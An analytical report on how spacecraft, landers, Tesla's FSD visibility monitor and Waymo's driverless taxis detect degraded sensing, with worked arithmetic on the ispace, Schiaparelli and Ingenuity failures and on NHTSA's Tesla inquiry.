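Small errors in each image measurement add up over a long drive. Planners mark dangerous areas as forbidden on a map made from orbit, and the rover enlarges these areas as its position uncertainty grows. If two forbidden areas lie 60 metres apart, an uncertainty of 10 metres leaves a corridor 40 metres wide between them. An uncertainty of 30 metres closes the corridor, even if the rover is exactly where its software places it.

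Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, report that the Perseverance rover covered 5,063 metres in 24 drives during a fast traverse of Jezero Crater in spring 2022, with its software planning 94.8% of the distance. Twenty-two drives lasted until the available time ran out, and a software bug ended another. The remaining drive stopped 470 metres into a three-day plan because the rover could no longer find a path between two crater rims that was certain to avoid both. Its planners had expected this and used new images to correct its position estimate, after which it drove on between the rims.

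One such stop in 5 km is too few to establish a rate, since the true average could be as frequent as one every 900 metres. The route also kept the number down, because the planners had chosen a 4.8 km detour around a field of sand ripples, where they expected the software to struggle, over a direct route half as long. Neither this paper nor *Roving on the Edge* reports how many of the rover's stops were necessary.

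JPL's engineers evidently thought too many of Perseverance's stops due to uncertainty about its position were unnecessary. *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) explains that the rover's estimate of its position could be off by up to 35 metres on a long drive, so it might stop early and wait for people to confirm it was safe. That could take a day or more, because the rover had to send a panorama to Earth for experts to match with orbital images.

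Perseverance can now find its own position by comparing its panorama with an orbital map stored on board. This takes about two minutes and is accurate to within about 25 centimetres. Engineers tested the software on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right place every time. That record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 98.6%. The rover first used the method in regular operations on 2 February 2026 and used it again two weeks later.

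The software runs on a commercial phone processor whose memory has developed faults, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. According to Maimone and colleagues, the first attempt on 2 February failed a memory check, but the next two gave identical results and the rover accepted the position.

Repeating the calculation works well for catching random memory errors, but it can't catch a mistake in matching the panorama to the map, because every run uses the same images, map and program and would probably repeat it. Such a mistake could be more dangerous than the old uncertainty, because the rover would shrink the margins around the forbidden areas while its position was wrong, and could drive towards a crater rim that it would previously have stopped short of.

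### Ingenuity and the ground it could not track

The small helicopter Ingenuity travelled to Mars with Perseverance and made 72 flights, although its designers had planned for no more than five. It tracked its movement much as the rover did, using a camera that pointed straight down. Between images, its software estimated the helicopter's motion from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. It then corrected that estimate using the movement of features in the images.

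Ingenuity's navigation software needs the correct time for each camera image. On the sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, it lost a single image about 54 seconds after take-off, and every later image carried the wrong time. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, explained in an account NASA published a few days later that the software compared each image with the helicopter's predicted position at a slightly different moment, so it kept correcting errors that did not exist. At 4 metres a second, with 30 images a second, a timestamp that is off by one image misplaces the helicopter by 13 centimetres.

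Ingenuity swung back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees, but landed within 5 metres of its target. Grip credited the generous stability margins in its flight controls and a decision to ignore the camera during the last part of every descent, so that a bad image could not disturb the landing. The camera and inertial sensors had both worked, and only the timing that linked them was wrong.

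Ingenuity's final flight, on 18 January 2024, was supposed to be a short vertical hop. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend 19 seconds after take-off. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter was over steep sand ripples with little texture, but its designers had built the system for flat, pebbly ground. By 32 seconds after take-off, it was on the surface and out of contact.

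Photographs taken later indicate that the Mars helicopter Ingenuity was moving quickly sideways when it landed. Investigators think it most likely hit the slope of a sand ripple and tipped so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped, but other explanations also fit the data.

Without the camera, sideways speed is difficult to control. If the software's estimate of vertical is off by 2 degrees, it will count a small part of Mars's gravity as sideways acceleration, or miss a real acceleration of the same size. The error in its speed estimate then grows by about 0.13 metres a second every second, reaching 1.6 metres a second over a 12-second descent. Hovering would not have helped, because it depends on the same speed estimate.

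Ten months later, Perseverance's cameras had the same problem as Ingenuity's on featureless ground, much as laser scanners do in smooth tunnels. The software on both vehicles could detect that it had too few features, but the rover still lost two days' progress and the helicopter was destroyed. Ingenuity had no good fallback once it was in the air. The best protection would have been to plan a flight that avoided that ground, or to carry a sensor that did not depend on texture. JPL expects the findings to help designers of future Mars helicopters, but no helicopter has flown on Mars since.

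### How ispace's software rejected a correct altitude

ispace's first lunar lander began its descent on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, from an altitude of about 100 km. Its software estimated altitude from inertial sensors and checked the result against a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews, reporting on the company's briefing, says the two agreed until the lander passed over the rim of Atlas Crater, where it was due to land.

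At the rim, the ground dropped by about 3 km, and the rangefinder correctly measured the increase in altitude. ispace (2023) found that the software treated this jump as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's readings from then on. The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre a second in an upright position. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. A fall of 5 km on the Moon takes about 80 seconds and ends at about 127 metres a second, which fits the company's figure of more than 100 metres a second for the impact speed.

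The consistency test shows why the software was almost bound to reject the reading. ispace's account does not give the limit it used, but with a gap of 3,000 metres the test becomes

d² = 3,000² / S

If the expected standard deviation of the gaps was 100 metres, S is 10,000 and d² is 900, a hundred times the looser threshold of 9. The reading would have passed only if the expected standard deviation had been set to at least 1,000 metres. The software would then also accept readings from a broken rangefinder that were wrong by up to 3 km, which would make the test useless near the ground.

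A better remedy is to correct the expected reading. A rangefinder measures the distance to the ground directly below, so predicting its reading requires a map of the ground as well as an estimate of the lander's height. If the map had included the 3 km drop, the expected reading would have risen with the real one at the rim, and the gap between them would have stayed small.

Permanently blocking the sensor made the mistake impossible to correct. The altitude estimate then depended only on the inertial sensors, whose errors grow with time. That may be why the final error was about 5 km, when the crater rim accounts for only 3 km, although ispace does not break the figure down. After its estimated altitude reached zero, the lander descended for another minute without touching anything, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

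The rule made more sense for the original landing site. ispace had planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, where a sudden 3 km jump in a sensor's readings would almost certainly mean the sensor was faulty. On the way into Atlas Crater, a working sensor was certain to show a jump of that size. The company changed the site after completing its main design review in February 2021. Mehta reports from the briefing, in *Moon Monday #129*, that ispace settled on the final target only a month before the December 2022 launch. ispace ran many landing simulations but concluded that they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route.

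ispace promised to change the software and simulate a wider range of conditions. Its second lander, Resilience, tried to land on 6 June 2025 and also crashed. Company officials said the software corrections had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025). ispace (2025) attributed this crash to the rangefinder itself, which began to give valid readings too late for the lander to slow down, probably because its performance had deteriorated in flight or had never been as good as expected. The rangefinder was a different model from the first lander's because the manufacturer had discontinued the earlier one (jatan.space, *Moon Monday #228*).

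Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the second lander last transmitted an altitude of 193 metres and a speed of 42 metres a second, less than five seconds before impact. No rule for choosing between sensors could have helped much by then. The lander had no good readings when it needed them, which is a different failure from that of the first lander, whose software discarded good readings.

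ispace responded by setting up an outside review, seeking more help from Japan's space agency and planning further tests of its landing sensors. It estimated that these changes would add up to 1.5 billion yen to the cost of its next two missions. Those landers will also carry cameras to help with landing, according to *Private Japanese moon lander crashed due to laser errors, ispace says*. Neither has flown yet, so the remedies remain untested.

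### How Schiaparelli calculated an altitude below ground

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent Schiaparelli to Mars to practise landing before a larger mission, but it crashed on 19 October 2016. The inquiry report, *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces the loss to a disturbance that began about a second after the lander deployed its parachute.

As the parachute filled, the lander swung back and forth about 2.5 times a second, faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor raised a flag to show that it had reached its maximum, and while the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily in one direction at that maximum rate. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) says this lasted about a second. By the end of that second, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees,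 which meant the lander appeared to be almost upside down.

The project team had believed that the flag would last only 15 milliseconds. At 165 degrees a second, the error would have reached only about 2.5 degrees in that time. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with an error that small. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when the team accepted the sensor, and nobody later tested how the sensor behaved at its limit.

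The wrong angle did no damage until the radar came on. The radar measured distance along the lander's axis, and the software converted this to altitude using

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle from vertical)

When a lander hangs straight down, its angle from vertical is zero and its altitude equals the radar distance. At an angle of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so multiplying a correct radar distance of 3.7 km by it gives an altitude of about −3.6 km.

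| Seconds after parachute release | What happened | What the software calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parachute filled and the lander swung rapidly | The lander was turning steadily in one direction |
| 40 | The front heat shield fell away on schedule | The lander was almost upside down |
| 56 | The radar came on and measured distance correctly | The lander was below ground |
| 83 | The software began to use the radar, despite a failed check | The radar had to be used to land |
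| 86 | The lander dropped its parachute and rear shell | It was low enough to do so |
| 88 to 91 | The thrusters fired for 3 seconds | It had too little energy left to need them |
| 91 to 125 | The lander fell from about 3.7 km | It was on the surface |
| 125 | It hit the ground at about 150 metres a second | |

Schiaparelli's software compared the radar with the inertial estimate and detected that the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from the radar. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without it, so they had the software use the radar anyway once the time limit passed. The procedure did not check the angle, so the software combined a correct radar reading with a wrong angle and got the wrong altitude. When the sensors on ispace's lander disagreed, its software instead kept its own estimate and discarded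 the rangefinder reading.

The rule for switching off the thrusters made recovery impossible. It added the lander's potential and kinetic energy and cut the thrusters when the total was low enough. Because the calculated altitude was −3.6 km, the total would have been negative unless the lander was falling at more than about 160 metres a second. The software therefore shut the thrusters down as soon as it was allowed to. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* says they should have fired for about 30 seconds. During the fall, the lander switched to surface mode and started up its instruments.

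The lander already had data showing that its estimated angle was wrong, because its radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if it had been pointing at the sky. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several checks for impossible results like this. For instance, altitude can't be negative, and it can't go from 3.7 km to below zero in a second. The software could also compare its estimates with the planned timeline of the descent.

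Detecting an impossible altitude would not have landed the craft by itself, so the inquiry also asked for backup modes that could attempt a landing with degraded information. Schiaparelli's radar had several beams, which the inquiry believed the software could have used to work out the lander's tilt. For the next mission, it recommended making full use of two inertial units and considering whether to ignore their readings while the parachute opened. It also called for harsher tests. The simulations had left out the parachute's pulsing at supersonic speed, and when NASA ran a more detailed model, many of the simulated descents exceeded the sensor's limit.

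According to the inquiry, ESA and its contractors had already planned changes that matched most of these recommendations. The mission they were meant for missed its 2020 launch, lost its Russian partner in 2022 and has still not flown, so the changes have not been tested in a real descent.

### When stopping is not an option

Many false alarms are acceptable for a rover. If an unnecessary stop wastes one day and getting stuck would lose the remaining 3,000 days of a mission, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting stuck is above 1 in 3,000. Perseverance's two stops on featureless ground were probably unnecessary, but they took little time, and they gave engineers 34 failures to study and a chance to try a different rule the same week.

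A lander can slow down for a while, but it can't wait for an answer. With a typical exhaust speed of 3 km a second, it burns fuel equal to about 3% of its mass for every minute it hovers above the Moon. Slowing down would be a sensible response to uncertainty for most robots, but ispace's first lander ran out of fuel while descending at less than walking pace. At that speed, it would have needed over 80 minutes to cover the last 5 km. Schiaparelli could have stayed on its parachute a little longer, but the parachute alone could not slow it enough to land.

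When a lander's sensors disagree, its software has to choose between them, and either choice can destroy the lander. Adding more checks doesn't remove that risk. A limit on sudden changes in altitude, like the one the Schiaparelli inquiry proposed, would have exposed the false altitude on Mars. But the same kind of limit could have rejected a correct rangefinder reading at the rim of Atlas Crater, where the true distance to the ground suddenly grew by 3 km.

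The two cases differ in what other information the software could use to settle the disagreement. On Mars, the radar echoes showed that the lander was the right way up. At Atlas Crater, a terrain map would have shown that the jump was real. Engineers can test for this before launch by simulating both a broken rangefinder over flat ground and a working one over a cliff, and requiring the software to make the right choice in each. A rule that always trusts the rangefinder, or always distrusts it, would pass only one of these tests.

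## The US investigation of Tesla's warnings about poor camera visibility

Unlike a lander, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has a driver on board, who must watch the road and step in whenever the software makes a mistake. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar from its driver-assistance system in mid-2021. It then developed software that detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warns the driver, and installed it on both new and existing cars.

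The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how well Tesla's camera visibility monitor works on an estimated 3.2 million cars. The monitor assesses only how clear the cameras' view is, but a driver who gets no warning could easily assume that the car is handling the conditions.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a car entered glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a safety recall. The table compares NHTSA's opening summaries for the two stages, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024 and 2026).

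| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Fatal crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Cars covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Suspected defect | The car does not react appropriately to poor visibility | The monitor does not detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately |

At the stage shown in the last row, NHTSA shifted the main focus of its inquiry from how FSD drives when camera visibility is poor to whether the software can detect the poor visibility.

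In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the monitor missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA learned of more crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In these, the monitor again missed the conditions or gave an alert too late for the driver to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

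The fatal crash happened in November 2023 on Interstate 17 in Arizona. According to the police account in *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*, two vehicles had collided and blocked a lane, and two people got out of a third vehicle to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y hit the third vehicle and one of the people who had got out of it, a 71-year-old woman, who died. The police said the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes and did not charge the driver. They also named glare as a factor in the first collision. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the woman's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and that the case settled on undisclosed terms.

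Tesla filed its report of this crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected, but not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

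### How much warning a driver needs

NHTSA has not published the warning times in seconds, but simple arithmetic shows what "immediately before" means at motorway speed. A car covers some distance while the driver reacts and more while it brakes. Dividing the total by the car's speed gives the shortest warning that lets it stop before a stationary obstacle:

warning time needed = reaction time + speed / (2 × braking)

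At 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour), with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the second term is about 2.1 seconds. Assuming a driver who is watching the road takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, the warning has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. Drivers may take up to 15 seconds to resume control, according to research that Gurău and colleagues cited in their road study. A driver who took that long would need about 17 seconds of warning.

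| Warning before impact | Distance to obstacle | Driver who brakes after 1.5 s | Driver who brakes after 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | Hits at 30 m/s | Hits at 30 m/s |
| 2 s | 60 m | Hits at 26 m/s | Hits at 30 m/s |
| 3 s | 90 m | Hits at 16 m/s | Hits at 30 m/s |
| 4 s | 120 m | Stops with 11 m to spare | Hits at 30 m/s |
| 18 s | 540 m | Stops | Stops with 26 m to spare |

The table assumes that the car holds its speed until the driver brakes. With a two-second warning, even the attentive driver's car still has 77% of its kinetic energy at impact. Swerving may take less time than stopping, but it is dangerous for a driver who can't see what is in the next lane.

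The 15-second figure may be too strict for FSD, since Tesla tells drivers to watch the road throughout, but some drivers don't. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked police car on a closed stretch of Interstate 80 in California, and its driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. Nobody has shown that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

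Warning time also changes how the monitor should be scored. If it gave an alert before eight of ten crashes in poor visibility, it would have caught 80% of the failures. But if five of those alerts came less than 3.6 seconds before impact, only 30% of the crashes would have had an alert early enough to help an attentive driver.

To alert drivers earlier, the monitor would have to react to weaker signs of trouble. This would also cause more false alarms, which drivers may learn to ignore.

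### The intervals NHTSA asked Tesla for

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The requests exclude conditions that a car can overcome on its own, such as ordinary rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights. NHTSA asks which of the remaining conditions the software recognises and drives through, which make it hand over to the driver, and which it can't recognise. It also asks Tesla to break the warning process into separate intervals.

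| Interval | What a long or short value would mean |
|---|---|
| Obscured view appears → software recognises it | If long, the monitor is slow |
| Recognition → decision to stay engaged or disengage | If long, the car keeps driving on doubtful images |
| Recognition → alert | If long, the software has information that the driver lacks |
| Alert → disengagement | If short, the software may let go before the driver is ready |
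| Last alert → crash | If short, the driver had no useful warning |

Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 30 metres a second and dust hides a stopped car 200 metres ahead. The Tesla will reach the car in 6.7 seconds. An attentive driver needs 3.6 seconds, which leaves the software about 3 seconds to recognise the dust and sound an alert. If recognition alone takes 4 seconds, sounding the alert faster won't give the driver enough time. If recognition takes half a second but the software then waits another 4 seconds for confirmation, engineers could fix the problem by changing the rule for alerts. The total delay is nearly the same in both cases, so investigators could not distinguish them by the time from last alert to crash.

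Drivers need enough time to react between the alert and the software's disengagement. If the software disengages one second after the alert and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car moving at 108 km/h travels 15 metres with nobody in control. NHTSA therefore also asks what the car does by itself at that point, such as braking. It also asks for any research Tesla has on driver reaction times, including how hand position and other activities affect them.

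Any average recognition time would leave out conditions that the software can't recognise, because they have no recognition time. A monitor that reacted to fog in half a second but never reacted to low sun would still have a short average delay. Asking for a separate list of these conditions covers what the average omits, although Tesla can list only the ones it has discovered.

Both this letter and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) request the number of alerts before each crash, divided into visual alerts, visual alerts with a sound, and alerts the driver never sees. An alert the driver never sees would mean that the monitor had worked but the system had failed to tell the driver. The earlier letter also requests an explanation of how each alert conveys the system's confidence that it can perform the driving task, which is close to requesting a report of competence.

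According to the July letter, a 2024 update turned Tesla's "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. The letter asks for the reasons and any tests of the effect on drivers. A quieter alert makes sense if most alerts were false or trivial, but a driver looking at the road or at a phone is more likely to miss a silent message on a screen. The reaction time in the formula begins only when the driver notices the message.

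NHTSA also asks Tesla for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, along with the alarm thresholds, for two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. In a separate request, it asks about any changes since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes increased the number of misses. All four counts are needed to tell whether a drop in false alarms reflects a better monitor or could be explained by a higher threshold alone.

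### The monitor depends on the cameras it is checking

Some camera faults are easy to recognise from the image, such as mud on the lens, which leaves a dark patch that stays still while the scene moves. Haze, thin dust and scattered sunlight are harder to recognise because they reduce contrast without leaving an obvious mark. A grey car 100 metres away can fade into a pale background, so that the image looks much like one of an empty road. The driving software then misses the car, and the monitor misses the poor visibility. Because the same loss of contrast causes both errors, neither result confirms the other.

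A monitor's average performance can hide this problem. Suppose low sun degrades the cameras' view in 1,000 drives, and the monitor warns the driver in 900 of them. In 20 of the 1,000, the driving software loses the vehicle ahead. If the monitor's errors were independent of the software's, the monitor would give no warning in about 2 of those 20. If the scenes that hide a vehicle also tend to cause monitor errors, it might give no warning in 10. It would still have detected 90% of the degraded views, but it would have missed half of the cases where the driver most needed a warning. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the monitor works when the driving software has failed, as well as how often it works overall.

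The additional crashes in NHTSA's summary fit this pattern but don't prove it. In these crashes, the software failed to warn in time and also failed to track a vehicle ahead. Investigators found these cases because they ended in crashes, and a crash is more likely when both systems fail, even if the failures are independent.

Training can build in the same blind spot. People who label camera images as clear or degraded just by looking at them may mark an image as clear when a car has vanished from it. Rabiee and Biswas avoided this by using a separate depth camera to label their robot's errors. A carmaker could do something similar by fitting radar to a few test cars and collecting every image in which the radar detects a vehicle but the cameras don't. Sunlight doesn't dazzle radar, and radar waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does. Radar would still be an imperfect reference,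 partly because it has difficulty telling a stopped car from a bridge or a road sign.

Tesla has studied the comparison in some form. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document is not public, and its title is not reliable evidence of what Tesla found.

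A monitor that uses only cameras can still look for other evidence of poor visibility by running consistency checks. If the software was tracking a car a second ago and the car disappears without turning off the road, something is probably wrong with the view. This check would help when the software loses track of a vehicle, but not when it never detected one. The software can also check how far ahead it can detect the lane markings, though this only works where the markings are clear.

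In Arizona, the sun also dazzled the driver, so an alert would have handed the car to someone who was struggling to see too. Slowing down early would have been a better fallback, because it works whether or not anyone can see. At 20 metres a second instead of 30, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops in about 59 metres instead of 109. But needless slowing annoys drivers and can cause rear-end collisions, so this fallback also depends on a monitor with few false alarms.

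### Tesla's position and direct photon counting

Tesla argues that the driver is responsible. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), which covers a separate FSD inquiry, reports that the company has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly warns drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla made the same point to NHTSA in an April 2024 briefing. On that view, a visibility warning is only a convenience, because the driver should be watching anyway.

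NHTSA replies that Tesla's advertising encourages drivers to expect more. In its July letter, the agency lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and chief executive Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency believes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. A driver who believed those two claims would have little reason to take over in fog unless the car gave a warning.

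Tesla says it handles glare with a method it calls direct photon counting. When an analyst asked about sun glare, fog and dust in April 2025, Musk replied that glare doesn't blind the cameras. In the transcript, Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he says that a camera normally passes its readings through an image processor, which washes out a picture taken towards the sun, but that Tesla's software bypasses the processor and uses the sensor's readings directly. According to NHTSA, Tesla claims this eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

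The idea is sound within limits. If the brightest parts of a scene send 100,000 photons to each pixel, and a simple processor divides that range evenly into 256 levels, each level covers about 390 photons. Rounding to these levels can hide a pedestrian who differs from the background by 100 photons, but the direct readings keep that difference.

They can't remove the glare, though. Photon counts vary at random by about the square root of their size. If a pixel receives 1,000 photons from the pedestrian and a neighbouring one receives 900 from the background, the random variation is about 32, so the difference of 100 stands out. If a dirty windscreen then scatters another 9,000 photons of sunlight onto both pixels, the counts become 10,000 and 9,900. The difference is still 100, but the random variation has also grown to about 100. Averaging over many pixels recovers some of the contrast,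 which helps more with a nearby pedestrian than a distant one. Once a pixel reaches its maximum count, the information is lost. In fog and dust, part of the light from the road ahead never reaches the camera.

If the driving software gets a better image, the monitor may also need to change. If the monitor still checked washed-out images that the driving software no longer uses, it would raise alarms over glare that the car could handle. If Tesla raised the alarm threshold to stop this, the monitor might miss dust, which photon counting does not fix. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds for this reason. It also asks for Tesla's test results, a list of the cars and software versions that use the method, and an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash.

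Tesla gave a partial answer on its April 2026 earnings call, when Lars Moravy, its vice-president for vehicle engineering, said that the company had changed its cameras some months earlier and that NHTSA's filing referred to older vehicles (EVWire, *Tesla TSLA Q1 2026 earnings call full transcript*, 2026). Transport Topics took this to mean that Tesla had changed the cameras on the older cars. He could also have meant that only newer cars have the changed cameras, in which case the older ones still have the cameras under investigation.

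Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, added that in recent versions FSD is unavailable if residue or similar stops the camera from seeing clearly. This is a useful check before a drive, and it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time. It can catch dirt that is already on the windscreen when the driver gets in, but it does little to prevent the kind of crash that started the inquiry, because a dust cloud or low sun can appear after the drive has begun.

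### Nine crashes and an unknown number of warnings

NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory crash reports or the press, and of the other two from Tesla. If the monitor gave a driver ten seconds' warning of fog and the driver slowed down, nobody filed a report. The nine crashes after missed or late warnings therefore don't show whether the monitor gave ten good warnings over the same period or a million. The record also leaves out drives on which the monitor missed the fog but nothing was in the way.

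The missing figure can't be worked out from distance driven. Elluswamy said in April 2026 that customers would soon have covered 10 billion miles with FSD, which would mean roughly one known crash of this kind per billion miles. But most of those miles were presumably in good visibility, where the monitor had nothing to detect, and the count of crashes is incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that it couldn't identify such crashes uniformly because of limitations in its data and labelling, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency is now examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

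A fair measure of the monitor would be based on drives selected by their conditions rather than by whether they ended in a crash. Tesla could use weather records and the sun's position to draw a random sample of drives through fog, dust and low sun, then have reviewers check whether and when the monitor responded. Selecting only drives the monitor had flagged would leave out the cases it missed.

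The public may never see such figures. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential permanently, arguing in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that releasing them would help competitors and reveal its analysis of FSD's effectiveness. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents in the investigation's file, nearly all of them fully redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction.

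Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. In October, Digital Trends still listed the inquiry as an engineering analysis that had not led to a recall, and NHTSA appears to have announced neither a finding nor a recall by early December. The agency could close the case without finding a defect, or require a recall or other action.

A recall would not settle whether the warnings work. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update to strengthen the safeguards on Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after crashes in cars that already had it.

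## Incident and recall records of driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, as Tesla's cars try to do when glare or dust spoils their view. If its software estimates that it may be unable to handle the road ahead, it has to slow down, stop, pull over or send a question to someone in an office. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its record includes failures in the cars' estimates of their own ability, in their fallback maneuvers, in the answers they received and in timing. Several of these failures appear in recall reports, in which a company tells NHTSA what went wrong and how it will fix it. Waymo's recalled taxis usually stay in service because the company owns them all and fixes them with software updates.

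### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistance for the company's fleet of 3,000 cars. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. They don't watch the cars continuously. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends an agent a question and then decides whether to use the answer. A message typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel between a car and an American centre, or 0.25 seconds if the centre is abroad.

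Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work and has published letters from several, including Waymo and the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026). Waymo writes that its agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. Most of Waymo's requests are therefore probably false alarms. On an ordinary day, it is sensible for the cars to ask this readily, because a needless question takes only a few seconds of an agent's time.

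Waymo declined to tell Senator Markey how often its cars request remote help, and its staffing sets an upper limit too loose to show whether they do so often or hardly ever. The fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If all 70 agents worked without a pause, they could give one answer for every 3 miles driven at 30 seconds per answer, or about one per mile at 10 seconds.

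### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that they should go, and these requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams.

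City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, as Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*. If all those stops were at dark signals and are included in the 7,000 crossings, nearly one crossing in four involved a long wait. The true share is probably lower, because some cars must have been stuck behind other traffic.

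A hypothetical example shows how such a queue grows. Twenty agents are free to answer questions from San Francisco, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. The cars normally send 20 requests a minute, but send 60 a minute for the first 15 minutes after the lights fail.

| Minutes after the lights fail | Cars waiting for an answer | Wait for a new request |
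|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 5 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 15 (surge ends) | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 25 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 0 | None |

The cars send 60 requests a minute, only 50% more than the agents can answer, but the last cars get their answers half an hour after the lights fail. Keeping up with the surge would take at least ten more agents. If the cars asked half as often, they would send 30 requests a minute and no queue would form.

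Each car's query may have been reasonable. But cars normally run into trouble at different times, whereas in a power cut the same uncertainty arises in hundreds of them at once. A car that assesses only its own junction can't account for this.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival might have freed cars that still had nowhere to go. Smith also argues that if a car simply pauses in a traffic lane while waiting for an answer, where a human driver would not, it arguably shouldn't count as fully driverless under the industry's own classification. Aurora requires that an unanswered request not affect the safety of its trucks, which would do something like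 pull off the freeway. That rule is harder to follow at a junction in a gridlocked city.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. The city called it 31 times (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026 and agreed that it relies too much on emergency crews to move its disabled cars.

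Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is a fair description of the staffing, but software also determined how readily the cars asked agents for help and where they stopped. Waymo's remedy included a software change that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should lead to fewer requests and shorter queues, but the cars will also cross some junctions where an agent might have told them to wait.

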